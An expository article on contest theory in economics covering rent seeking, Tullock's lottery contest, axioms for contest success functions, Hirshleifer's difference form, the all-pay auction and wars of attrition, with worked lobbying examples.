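# Rent-seeking contests and wars of attrition: Tullock's model, timed stopping and rent dissipation

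## Rents, contests and the terms used to analyse them

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which people spend money, effort or time trying to win a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Lobbying is the standard example. Suppose a government will issue one licence to import a good, the licence will bring its holder a profit of 100, and two firms want it. Each hires lobbyists and sends executives to the capital. Only one firm gets the licence, but both have paid for their campaigns. Contest theorists try to work out how much the two firms will spend, and so how much of the 100 will remain after their spending is subtracted.

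### Rents and rent seeking

The profit of 100 is a rent, meaning a gain above what it takes to bring a resource into use. The term goes back to the economist David Ricardo and has little to do with the rent on a flat. David Henderson, in Econlib's encyclopedia of economics, gives the example of an employee who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000. The employee's rent is $20,000. An importer with the licence would likewise stay in business for an ordinary return, but earns 100 more because nobody else may import.

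The winner receives the prize, written V. V is measured in the same units as effort, which is any money, work or time that a contestant spends on winning and that a loser does not recover. Contestants may value the prize differently. If one firm already owns warehouses at the port and its rival would have to build them, the licence might be worth 100 to the first firm and only 50 to the rival.

Economists use "rent seeking" to mean lobbying a government for special privileges, which is narrower than the words suggest. Henderson points out that an employee who asks for a raise is also seeking a rent, and he thinks "privilege seeking" would have been a better name. Following the economist James Buchanan, Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, distinguishes rent seeking from profit seeking, which creates value. For example, a firm that earns 100 by designing a cheaper pump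 also benefits its customers, who get the cheaper pump. Rent seeking uses up valuable resources to move existing value from one owner to another. In the licence example, the quantity of imports is the same whether the firms spend nothing or 50 each.

Economists disagree about how broadly to define rent-seeking. Gordon Tullock, who began the subject, wanted to keep the term for lobbying that leaves society poorer, as Charles Rowley explains in the introduction to Tullock (2005), *The Rent-Seeking Society*. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, apply it to competition for any privileged benefit and find many examples in universities, where academics compete for editorships and the favour of deans. Patents are hard to classify because laboratories racing for the same one may duplicate each other's work, but the race still produces an invention.

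The word "contest" avoids the dispute because it is neutral about whether the effort is useful. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* covers elections, lawsuits, wars, sport and research races as well as lobbying. In all of these, the participants compete for property rights, whereas buyers and sellers in a market exchange rights they already hold.

### Where the economics came from

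By the early 1960s economists had a standard way to calculate the harm from monopoly, and it produced very small estimates. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two for the United States, of 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. The method counted only the loss from purchases that high prices prevented. It treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to owners, and therefore as no loss to society.

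Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) started from those small numbers. He objected that people will spend resources to obtain a valuable transfer. Suppose a firm earns almost nothing under competition and would earn $100 as a monopolist. If it can drive out its rivals by spending $99, it will do so, and its accounts will then show a profit of $1. An economist who reads the accounts will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters, although $99 of resources went into creating it. Theft similarly only transfers money, but thieves put time and tools into stealing and householders buy locks. Three journals rejected the paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the argument to charity, government redistribution and war, where some people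 invest in obtaining a transfer and others in preventing one.

Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974 without having seen Tullock's work. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes how firms compete for import licences, and how the form of their effort varies with the way licences are allocated. Where officials hand out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may build unneeded plant to get more licences. Where they divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers enter the trade, each operating below its efficient size. Where officials choose the recipients at their discretion, firms travel to the capital, move their offices there, pay bribes or hire officials' relatives.

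Krueger also estimated the size of the prizes. For India in 1964 she put rents at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, with about 70 percent of that coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968 she had prices for a sample covering about a tenth of imports. The goods had cost 1,443 million lira to land, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a markup of 50 percent, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences, which implied rents of about 15 percent of national product. These figures are rough, as she said, and they measure what the licences were worth to their holders. Tollison reports them as the amounts the two countries wasted, which assumes that firms spent the whole value of the licences on getting them. Krueger did not measure that spending.

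Posner (1974) made this assumption explicit in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper published in a journal the following year. In his account, firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from seeking it is zero, so their combined spending equals its value. The two firms would therefore spend 100 between them on a licence worth 100.

Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008) opens by remarking that most of the papers published alongside it assume rent seekers together spend the full value of the prize, and that this is "not necessarily true". Tullock replaced the assumption with a game. As Hillman and Ursprung (2016) describe it in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, each rent seeker chooses an outlay to maximise his or her own expected gain, and the outlays determine the probabilities of winning. Rowley compares a later version to a lottery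 in which contestants buy as many tickets as they like and somebody draws one from a hat. Total spending can then be calculated instead of assumed, and it can be less than the value of the prize.

### A separate origin in biology

Biologists came to a closely related problem by asking why animals of the same species so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on each other. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) sought an explanation in which each animal's behaviour serves its own reproduction, whereas a common answer had been that restraint is good for the species.

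He distinguished two kinds of harmless fight. In a tournament, such as a shoving match between stags with locked antlers, the bigger and stronger animal wins. In a display, there is no physical contact, or none that settles the outcome, and the animal that carries on longer wins. Persisting takes time and energy, and the winner uses as much of both as the loser because the contest lasts until one of them leaves. Later writers call this game the war of attrition. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), who use that name, describe the original version as a game between two contestants who value the prize equally, with a cost of competing that rises with the length of the contest.

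Maynard Smith's prize resembles an economist's rent. When two birds dispute a territory, the loser can usually breed elsewhere, if less well, so the value of winning is the number of extra offspring a bird can expect in the disputed territory compared with the next best place. Reproductive success also provides a common unit for measuring gains and losses, which human conflicts often lack. It is hard to compare a broken leg with a sum of money, but an injury, a lost week and a good nesting site all affect how many young an animal raises.

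### The vocabulary of game theory

Both literatures treat a contest as a game: a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. Corchón, in *The theory of contests* (2007), lists what a contest needs in particular, namely contestants, efforts made before anyone receives the prize, the prize itself, the cost of each effort, and a contest success function. This last is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's probability of winning. When each contestant pays exactly his or her own effort, the expected payoff is

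expected payoff = (probability of winning × V) − effort.

A firm that spends 30 and so gets a 60 percent chance of winning the licence has an expected payoff of 60 − 30 = 30.

The formula assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. A risk-neutral firm values a 50 percent chance of 100 at exactly 50, but a risk-averse firm might prefer a certain 45. Hillman and Long note that risk-averse contestants do not value a 50 percent chance of the whole prize the same as half the prize for certain, although the formula gives both the same value.

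A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' choices. Suppose the ministry gives the licence to whichever firm spends more, and firms spend in whole units. If a firm's rival spends 30, its best response is to spend 31, which gives it a payoff of 69. If the rival spends 100, its best response is to spend nothing.

In a Nash equilibrium every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by being the only one to change. Suppose two firms want a licence worth 100, and a lobbying campaign costs a fixed 20. If only one firm lobbies, it gets the licence, and otherwise the ministry tosses a coin. Each firm can expect 50 if neither lobbies and 50 − 20 = 30 if both do. Both would be better off if neither lobbied, but that is not an equilibrium, because a firm that lobbied alone would get 100 − 20 = 80. Both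 lobbying is an equilibrium, because a firm that withdrew would drop from 30 to 0. So both lobby, spending 40 in total, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had lobbied.

Some equilibria involve mixed strategies, which are plans to choose an action at random with set probabilities. Suppose the cost of the campaign rises to 60 and the ministry keeps the licence if nobody lobbies. A firm that lobbies alone now gains 40, each firm expects to lose 10 if both lobby, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. If each firm lobbies with probability 0.8, its rival expects 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0 from lobbying, the same as from staying out. Neither firm can then gain by changing its strategy, so the pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The game has two other equilibria, in each of which one firm always lobbies and the other never does.

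Maynard Smith interpreted randomisation by animals in two ways. Each individual may vary its behaviour from one contest to the next, or each may behave consistently while the population contains different types in the right proportions. He also required a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly the whole population follows it, a rare mutant that behaves differently does not spread.

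### Who wins, who pays and who can stop

Contest models use different rules to determine the winner. In a lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so someone who exerts less effort than a rival can still win. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who exerts the most effort always wins.

The payment rule is a separate matter. Lobbyists keep their fees whatever happens, so each firm pays for its own campaign. In a war of attrition the contest ends when one side gives up, and the more patient side never has to pay the full amount that it was ready to pay. *Essays on Contest theory*, a doctoral dissertation, brings many such games into one general form by letting the payoff from winning, and likewise the payoff from losing, depend on one's own effort and on the rival's. Suppose that one firm is willing to go to 30 and the other to 20:

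| Contest | Who wins | What the two firms pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | The 30 firm with probability 60%, the 20 firm with probability 40% | 30 and 20 | 50 |
| All-pay auction | The 30 firm for certain | 30 and 20 | 50 |
| War of attrition | The 30 firm for certain | 20 and 20 | 40 |

The totals differ only because the amounts 30 and 20 are the same in every row. Contestants who know the rules will choose different amounts under each rule.

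Contests also differ in whether contestants commit in advance or can watch each other and decide when to stop. A firm that pays up front for a year-long campaign has committed. Two shops that both lose money in a town with room for only one can check every month whether the other is still open. Players do not necessarily revise their plans just because a contest takes time. Maynard Smith's animals display for minutes or hours, but in his model each decides beforehand how long it will persist.

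### The dissipation rate

The dissipation rate is the expected total spending of all contestants divided by the value of the prize. When both firms run the campaign that costs 20, the rate is 40/100, or 0.4. In the game with random lobbying at a cost of 60, expected spending is 2 × 0.8 × 60 = 96, and the rate is 0.96. In that game, both firms lobby with probability 0.64, spending 120 on a licence worth 100, and neither spends anything with probability 0.04. Spending above the value of the prize is called overdissipation. Because it can occur in a particular outcome even when expected spending is below the value of the prize, one has to say which of the two is meant. If the licence is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other, one also has to say which value goes in the denominator.

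A high dissipation rate can overstate social waste, because some of the spending may be a transfer. If a firm bribes an official with 20, the firm is 20 poorer and the official is 20 richer. Tollison therefore excludes bribes from the cost of rent seeking and counts only the real resources that contestants use up. Krueger was less willing to treat bribes as mere transfers. She argued that if officials can expect bribes, people will compete for government posts by staying longer in education or by going without work while they wait for an appointment.

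## Tullock's contest: more effort buys a better chance

In the simplest version of Tullock's lottery, each unit of effort buys one ticket. In the general version, an effort of x buys xʳ tickets. With n contestants, contestant i therefore wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. When r is 2, contestants who double their effort get four times as many tickets. When r is 0.5, they have to quadruple their effort to get twice as many. The table applies the formula to two firms that spend 60 and 40.

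| r | Tickets for the firm spending 60 | Tickets for the firm spending 40 | Chance that the firm spending 60 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 69% |
| 10 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 98% |

At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the contest turns into an all-pay auction. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) treats r as a measure of how well the organiser can observe effort. On that reading, r is higher for a ministry that scores every page of the applications than for one that skims them. An organiser may choose to look less carefully, because an easier contest attracts more entrants.

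If nobody makes any effort, the formula gives 0/0, so the model needs a separate rule. Corchón gives everyone an equal chance, whereas Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, assume that nobody gets the prize. Under either rule, zero effort by everyone is not an equilibrium when r is positive, because one contestant could win for certain with a tiny effort.

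### What equal contestants spend

Suppose that all n contestants value the prize at V. Contestant i's expected payoff is

V xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + S) − xᵢ,

where S is the number of tickets that the rivals hold between them. One more unit of effort costs 1. At the best level of effort it must also add exactly 1 to the expected prize, since otherwise the contestant would gain by spending slightly more or slightly less. Differentiating the payoff turns this into the first-order condition

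r V xᵢʳ⁻¹ S / (xᵢʳ + S)² = 1.

The contestants are identical, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same effort x. Then S equals (n − 1)xʳ, the denominator equals n²x²ʳ, and most of the powers of x cancel. What remains is

effort of each = r(n − 1)V / n², and total effort = r(n − 1)V / n.

For a prize of 100 this gives the following amounts:

| Contestants | r | Each spends | Total | Expected payoff of each |
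|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Each of five contestants spends less than each of two would, but the five spend more in total. Doubling r doubles each contestant's spending but doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, because they all raise their effort by the same amount.

In the two-firm lottery contest, a firm's best response to a rival that spends y is to spend √(100y) − y. It should spend 16 against a rival that spends 4, 25 against one that spends 25, 16 against one that spends 64, and nothing against one that spends 100. Unusually, the best response rises with the rival's spending up to 25 and then falls.

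The number of contestants can depend on what people could earn elsewhere. Corchón combines the model with Krueger's idea that people choose between joining a contest and doing productive work. In a lottery contest for 100, each of n contestants expects a net gain of 100/n². If productive work pays 4, people enter until there are five contestants, because each then expects to gain 4 from the contest. If the pay for productive work drops to 1, ten people enter and total spending on the contest rises from 80 to 90.

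### When staying out is better

The formula for equal contestants fails once r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and 1.25 for five. Each contestant wins with probability 1/n, so each has an expected payoff of V/n − r(n − 1)V/n². Above that limit the payoff is negative, and any contestant can get zero by staying out. If r is 3 and two contestants compete for a prize of 100, by the formula each spends 75 for an even chance of winning and expects to lose 25.

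It may seem odd that the first-order condition can lead to a loss. The condition only finds efforts from which a small change would not help, and quitting is a large change. When r is above 1, the first few units of effort buy very little, so a contestant has to spend a lot before the spending is worthwhile. Suppose r is 2 and the rival spends 50:

| Own effort | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
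|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 4% | −6 |
| 25 | 20% | −5 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 75 | 69% | −6 |

Spending 0 and spending 50 are equally good, and any other amount is worse. If the rival spent more than 50, spending 0 would be the only best response.

When there are more than two contestants and r is between 1 and 2, some of them can stay out while the rest compete. Cornes and Hartley prove that at most r/(r − 1) contestants spend anything in equilibrium. With five firms and r = 1.5, the limit is three. If all five followed the formula, each would spend 24 for an expected prize of 20, so that is not an equilibrium. In some equilibria three firms spend 33.3 each and expect to break even, and in others two firms spend 37.5 each and expect to gain 12.5. The model does not determine which firms stay out, or whether two or three compete. Cornes and Hartley acknowledge that predicting any one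 of these outcomes requires assuming that the firms can somehow coordinate on it.

Above r = 2, identical contestants have no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each chooses one fixed level of effort. They have to randomise their effort, as contestants in an all-pay auction do.

### Unequal values

Now suppose r is 1 and the licence is worth v₁ to one firm and v₂ to the other. The two first-order conditions are

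v₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and v₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Together they imply that v₁x₂ = v₂x₁, so the firms' efforts are in the same proportion as their values. Substituting this back into either condition gives

total effort = v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), and first firm's chance of winning = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂).

With values of 100 and 50, total effort is 33.3. The stronger firm spends 22.2 and wins two times in three. The weaker firm, which would have to build its own warehouses, spends 11.1 and still wins one time in three. Their expected payoffs are 44.4 and 5.6. Two firms that both valued the licence at 100 would spend 25 each, so the inequality makes both firms spend less. The weaker firm cuts back because it has less to gain, and the stronger firm can then cut back a little because it faces less opposition.

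The stronger firm in this example would prefer a free coin toss, which would be worth 50 to it. Corchón shows that the stronger contestant does better in the contest than in a coin toss only if it values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as much as its rival does. Two equal contestants always do worse in the contest, because they spend effort to get the same even chance that a coin toss would give them.

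Inequality also lowers the limit on r. Cornes and Hartley show that for any r above 1, a large enough advantage on one side leaves two contestants without a pure-strategy equilibrium. With values of 100 and 50, the limit is about 1.38 instead of 2. At r = 1.5, under the first-order conditions, the weaker firm would spend 14.5 for a 26 percent chance of 50, which is worth only 13.1, so it would do better to quit. But if it quit, the stronger firm would cut its spending to almost nothing, and then the weaker firm would want to come back.

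### Who drops out

In a lottery contest, two firms will always both spend something, but when there are three or more, those that value the prize least may spend nothing. If the firms already competing spend X in total, a newcomer that spends a small amount gets a chance of winning of about 1/X per unit spent. That chance is worth v/X to a firm that values the prize at v, so entering is profitable only if v is greater than X.

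To find out who competes, rank the contestants by value, start with the top two, and keep adding the next one as long as its value exceeds what those already in would spend between them. With p contestants in, that total is

(p − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₚ).

Firms that value the licence at 100 and 50 spend 33.3 between them, so a third firm that values it at 30 stays out. A third firm that values it at 40 enters, spends 3.3 and wins 9 percent of the time. Total spending rises to 36.4, so a fourth firm would enter only if it valued the licence at more than that. Having more strong contestants can also crowd out weaker ones. Two firms that value the licence at 100 spend 50 between them, which keeps out any firm that values it at 50 or less.

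Cornes and Hartley have a quicker way to reach the same result. If total effort is X, a contestant with value v must have a winning chance of 1 − X/v, or zero if v is below X. They call this the contestant's share function. The equilibrium total is the X at which these chances add up to 1. For values of 100 and 50, a total of 33.3 gives chances of two thirds and one third.

This rule applies at r = 1. When r is below 1, nobody drops out, because the return on the first unit of effort is infinite. Cornes and Hartley find that implausible and suggest a modified function that makes this return high but finite.

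Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, apply the drop-out rule to platforms such as Topcoder, where clients post problems as contests with prizes and workers choose which to enter. Once the entrants to each contest are known, the formula gives each worker's effort and therefore what they can expect to gain. In the simplest case, every worker enters one contest and values all the contests equally. The platform can then place workers one at a time, from the highest value to the lowest, in whichever contest is best for them given the placements so far. Thach and colleagues prove that no worker will want to switch afterwards.

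### Why a ratio?

Tullock's formula is convenient, but that alone is no reason to believe that ministries or courts behave this way. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, started from axioms, general conditions that one might want any contest success function to meet, and worked out which functions meet them. Corchón's version lists six axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
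|---|---|---|
| Imperfect discrimination | Anyone who makes some effort has some chance | An all-pay auction, in which a smaller effort never wins |
| Monotonicity | More effort raises one's own chance and lowers the rivals' chances | A coin toss that ignores effort |
| Anonymity | Chances depend on the efforts, not on who makes them | A minister who favours a cousin's firm |
| Independence | The efforts of people who are not in the contest do not matter | A judge who compares two finalists with an eliminated candidate |
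| Consistency | When a contestant leaves, the others' chances stay in the same proportion | A rival whose departure helps one contestant more than another |
| Homogeneity | Multiplying all efforts by the same number changes nothing | A head start worth ten hours of work |

The first five are equivalent to a rule in which each contestant's effort earns a number of tickets and their chance of winning is their share of all the tickets. They don't determine how many tickets a given effort earns. Homogeneity requires the chances to stay the same when all the contestants double their efforts together, so if doubling the effort triples one contestant's tickets, it must triple everyone's, at every level of effort. Only a power of effort has this property, which gives Tullock's xʳ.

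One argument for homogeneity is that the result should not depend on whether effort is counted in dollars or cents. As Corchón points out, this argument is harder to apply when effort means attention or quality of work. Homogeneity also implies that spending $2 against $1 gives the same chance of winning as spending $2 million against $1 million. And it produces a jump at zero, where a contestant who spends a penny is certain to beat a rival who spends nothing but has only an even chance against one who also spends a penny.

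Independence and consistency together make up Luce's choice axiom, which comes from R. Duncan Luce's work on individual choice in the 1950s. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that the axiom requires the outcome between any two parties to depend only on those two parties' efforts. A real lottery meets this requirement. Suppose three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 tickets. If the third firm withdraws its tickets, the other two still hold 50 and 30, and their chances rise to 62.5 and 37.5 percent.

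Corchón's counterexample is a sports league. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 wins one match against Team 2 and draws the other. Team 2 beats Team 3 twice. Either Team 1 or Team 3 wins both of their matches against each other, with equal probability. If Team 3 wins both, Teams 1, 2 and 3 finish with 4, 7 and 6 points, and Team 2 wins the league. If Team 1 wins both, they finish with 10, 7 and 0, and Team 1 wins it. Teams 1 and 2 therefore each have an even chance of the title. Without Team 3, Team 1 would be certain to finish above Team 2, although neither has changed its effort.

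The same thing can happen in lobbying. Suppose two of three firms come from the same province, and the minister first chooses a province and then picks a firm from it. If one of those two firms withdraws, its chance of winning passes to the other, and the third firm gains nothing. The axiom is reasonable when each contestant's effort counts separately towards a single draw, but it poorly describes contests with separate matches, shared supporters or alliances.

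It also doesn't apply to the running example, where only two firms compete for the licence, so there is no smaller contest to compare with the full one. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the proofs work only for three or more contestants. The ratio form therefore needs a different justification in the two-firm case.

### Favourites and head starts

Anonymity is the easiest axiom to give up, because real contests often have favourites. Riis and Clark's note *Contest success functions* (1997), which extends Skaperdas's paper of the same name, drops anonymity but keeps Luce's axiom and homogeneity. The result is Tullock's formula with a personal weight aᵢ for each contestant, so contestant i holds aᵢxᵢʳ tickets.

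Suppose r is 1, both firms value the licence at 100, and the ministry counts each of the first firm's tickets twice. In equilibrium, each firm spends 22.2. The bias reduces total spending from 50 to 44.4 and raises the first firm's chance of winning from one half to two thirds. Corchón shows that two contestants with equal values and costs make equal efforts whatever the weights, as long as the success function is homogeneous.

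A head start is a different kind of advantage, since it gives a contestant some tickets before anyone makes any effort. Homogeneity rules it out. In Yu's example, three contestants have one free ticket each and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The first holds three of the six tickets, which gives a chance of one half. If everyone doubles their effort, the first holds five of nine, and the chance rises to 56 percent because the free tickets now matter less.

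Yu replaces homogeneity with a weaker condition: scaling all efforts by the same factor must not change how much one contestant's effort reduces another's chance, relative to the reverse effect. The resulting formula gives each contestant bᵢ + aᵢxᵢʳ tickets, where bᵢ is the head start. Applied economists often use head starts to model favouritism or affirmative action. In Tullock's own formula, a contestant who makes no effort has no tickets, as if absent, which fits poorly with an incumbent politician or an established supplier.

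### Shares instead of chances

The formula can also describe how a prize is divided. Both Corchón and Deng et al. let pᵢ be the fraction of the prize that contestant i receives. Two firms that spend 60 and 40 would then get 60 and 40 percent of the import quota with certainty. The calculations are the same for risk-neutral contestants, so all the equilibria above still hold. The import licences Krueger described, which officials handed out in proportion to factory capacity, approximate such a contest with r = 1.

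The share reading also has its own justification. Corchón and Matthias Dahm showed that a general form of the ratio rule coincides with the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing a gain between parties with unequal bargaining power. This solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, after raising each gain to a power equal to that party's weight. If the weights are the efforts 60 and 40, the solution is a 60–40 split. The result holds for two parties, the case that the axioms leave out, but it assumes that effort translates directly into bargaining power.

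For some contests, the ratio follows from how the contest works. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for research trials and the best design wins. If one firm runs 60 trials and another runs 40, and each trial is equally likely to produce the best design, the first firm's chance of winning is 60 percent, its share of the trials, as in a lottery contest.

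### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

In 1989 the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed a function in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x₁ − x₂))).

The constant k plays a role similar to that of r. Skaperdas derived this function too, by replacing homogeneity with the condition that adding the same amount to every effort leaves the chances of winning unchanged. The table compares it with the lottery contest, with k set to 0.05.

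| Efforts | First contestant's chance, lottery contest | First contestant's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 60% | 88% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 73% |
| 30 and 10 | 75% | 73% |
| 20 and 0 | 100% | 73% |

The two models differ most in the last row. In Tullock's contest, a side that spends nothing against an active rival always loses. In Hirshleifer's, it still wins about a quarter of the time, which may be more realistic for a lawsuit in which the judge also looks at the facts. Corchón objects that in difference forms the chances depend on the units of effort. Restating k whenever the units change fixes this, but a value of k estimated from small contests would still be a poor guide to large ones.

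The choice between the ratio and difference forms depends partly on how luck affects performance. Jia and colleagues show that the difference form arises if a contestant's performance is effort plus luck, and the ratio form if it is effort multiplied by luck, given particular distributions of luck in each case. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of functions that mixes the two invariance conditions and includes both of Skaperdas's forms as special cases.

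The equilibria are very different. In Hirshleifer's contest, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by at most k/4. If k is 0.03 and the licence is worth 100 to both firms, an extra unit is worth at most 0.75, which is less than its cost of 1, so neither firm spends anything. If k is 0.05, an extra unit is worth 1.25 whenever the firms spend the same amount, however large that amount is. Each firm then wants to spend slightly more than the other until one would do better to spend nothing, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If k is still 0.05 but the licence is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other, the first firm spends 19.2 and the second spends nothing but still wins 28 percent of the time.

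These cases fit a general result in Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, which covers any number of contestants who value the prize differently. At most one contestant is active when luck matters a good deal, but when it matters little, some contestants randomise and the outcome comes to resemble an all-pay auction. Jia and colleagues attribute the greater popularity of Tullock's form partly to this lack of pure-strategy equilibria, a reason of convenience that has no bearing on which form is more accurate.

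### Suppression and empowerment

Tullock's formula also assumes that extra effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this property suppression in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, and it holds for every positive r. Suppose two firms in a lottery contest spend 60 and 40. One more unit of effort raises the trailing firm's chance by about 0.60 percentage points. If the leader increases its spending to 80, the same unit raises the trailing firm's chance by only 0.56 points.

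In some contests, one side's effort may instead make the other side's effort more productive, which Sorokin and Matros call empowerment. In a patent race with weak legal protection, the follower can learn from the leader's results by imitating them or hiring the leader's staff, and this makes its own research more productive. Where protection is strong, more research by the leader closes off options for the follower.

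To compare suppression and empowerment, they use a simple polynomial for the chance of winning, with one parameter, a, that is positive under suppression and negative under empowerment. With two identical contestants, moving from empowerment towards suppression at first increases effort, because a lead becomes more valuable. Past a certain point the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears, the contestants randomise, and average effort falls. In one example, with a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.5 per unit of effort, each contestant's average effort is 0.25 at a = 0, 0.5 at a = 2 and 0.25 at a = 4. They also find that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should conceal information about the contestants' costs under suppression and reveal it under empowerment.

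Sorokin and Matros chose the polynomial because it is easy to calculate with and did not derive it from axioms. It can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1, which they have to cut off. Nobody has yet measured the parameter *a* for an actual patent race or election. Their claim that Tullock's formula is always suppressive follows from differentiating the formula, so it does not depend on the polynomial.

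They also return to a difficulty in Tullock's 1980 paper, which divided its tables of results into three zones. In Zones II and III, the formula has contestants spending more in total than the prize is worth. For equal contestants, total spending of r(n − 1)V/n is greater than V exactly when r is greater than n/(n − 1), and each would then do better by staying out. Tullock called the two zones "intellectually fascinating" but of little practical help, and concentrated on ways to return to Zone I, such as biasing the contest or restricting entry. Sorokin and Matros keep the contest unbiased and the contestants identical, but let them randomise.

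## Contests in which the largest effort wins

As r grows without bound, Tullock's contest approaches the all-pay auction, in which the firm that spends the most wins, however small its lead. Firms that spend the same amount have equal chances. The contest resembles a sealed-bid auction, except that the losers also pay their bids. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that economists have used it to model lobbying, research races, election campaigns and competition for promotion.

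### Why no fixed effort is stable

Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth 100, and each knows what the other is spending. They outbid each other until spending approaches 100 and one firm gives up. The other can then cut its spending to 1, and the first then returns with 2.

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that no set of fixed efforts is stable, whatever the number of contestants. Anyone who spends something, but less than the top spender, is certain to lose and would do better to spend nothing, so in a stable outcome everyone who spends anything must spend the same amount. But if only one contestant spends, that contestant could still win with less. If several tie, each could win outright by adding a tiny amount. If nobody spends, a tiny effort would win the whole prize. Any equilibrium must therefore involve mixed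 strategies.

### The equilibrium between equal contestants

Let F(x) be the probability that a contestant spends x or less, and suppose that all n contestants randomise in the same way. A contestant who spends x wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, so the expected payoff is

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ V − x.

Contestants cannot choose any single amount with positive probability. If rivals sometimes spent exactly 30, spending just 0.01 more would noticeably raise the chance of winning, so nobody would choose 30. The range of efforts must also start at zero. If the lowest were 10, a contestant who spent 10 would be certain to lose and would do better to spend nothing.

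A contestant who spends almost nothing almost always loses, and so expects a payoff of about zero. People randomise only among actions that are equally good for them, so every other effort in use must also give an expected payoff of zero. Setting the expression above to zero gives Hillman and Samet's solution:

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V.

Since someone always receives the prize and nobody expects to gain, expected total spending must equal V. Each contestant therefore spends V/n on average. With two contestants and a prize of 100, F(x) is x/100, which means that every amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely. With more contestants, small efforts become more common:

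| Contestants | Average effort of each | Median effort of each | Chance that a contestant spends less than 10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 10% | 100 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 32% | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 | 56% | 100 |

In a lottery contest for the same prize of 100, two contestants spend a total of 50 and five spend a total of 80. Posner assumed free entry when he argued that rivals spend the whole value of a monopoly. In the all-pay auction, just two firms spend the full 100 on average, though they may spend more or less in a particular contest.

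In equilibrium, a firm gains nothing by randomising in these proportions, since every amount from 0 to 100 earns it zero on average. The proportions matter because its rival could exploit any others. If a firm never spent more than 80, for example, its rival could spend 80, win for certain and keep 20.

Two equal contestants have only one equilibrium, but with three or more there are others. Baye and colleagues found a continuum of them, whereas Hillman and Samet had thought that they differed only in how many contestants stayed out altogether. In one, for a prize of 100, the third contestant stays out half the time and otherwise spends more than 25, while the first two choose amounts below 25 more often than they would in a two-person contest. Expected total spending is 100 in all of these equilibria, and everyone's expected payoff is zero.

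### Minimum outlays and risk aversion

Now suppose that an application costs at least 20 to prepare, and that the ministry keeps the licence if nobody applies. Hillman and Samet show that amounts of 20 or more keep the same probabilities as before, and contestants who would have spent less than the minimum now stay out. If the minimum is c, each contestant stays out with probability (c/V)^(1/(n−1)), and expected total spending is

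V − (cⁿ/V)^(1/(n−1)).

With two firms, each stays out with probability 0.2, and their expected total spending is 96. Neither applies with probability 0.04, so the expected value of the licence awarded is also 96, and the firms still spend the full expected value of what they receive. With five firms, expected total spending falls to 86.6, because each firm is more likely to stay out and the chance of having no applicant rises to 13 percent. As the number of firms grows, the total approaches V − c, or 80.

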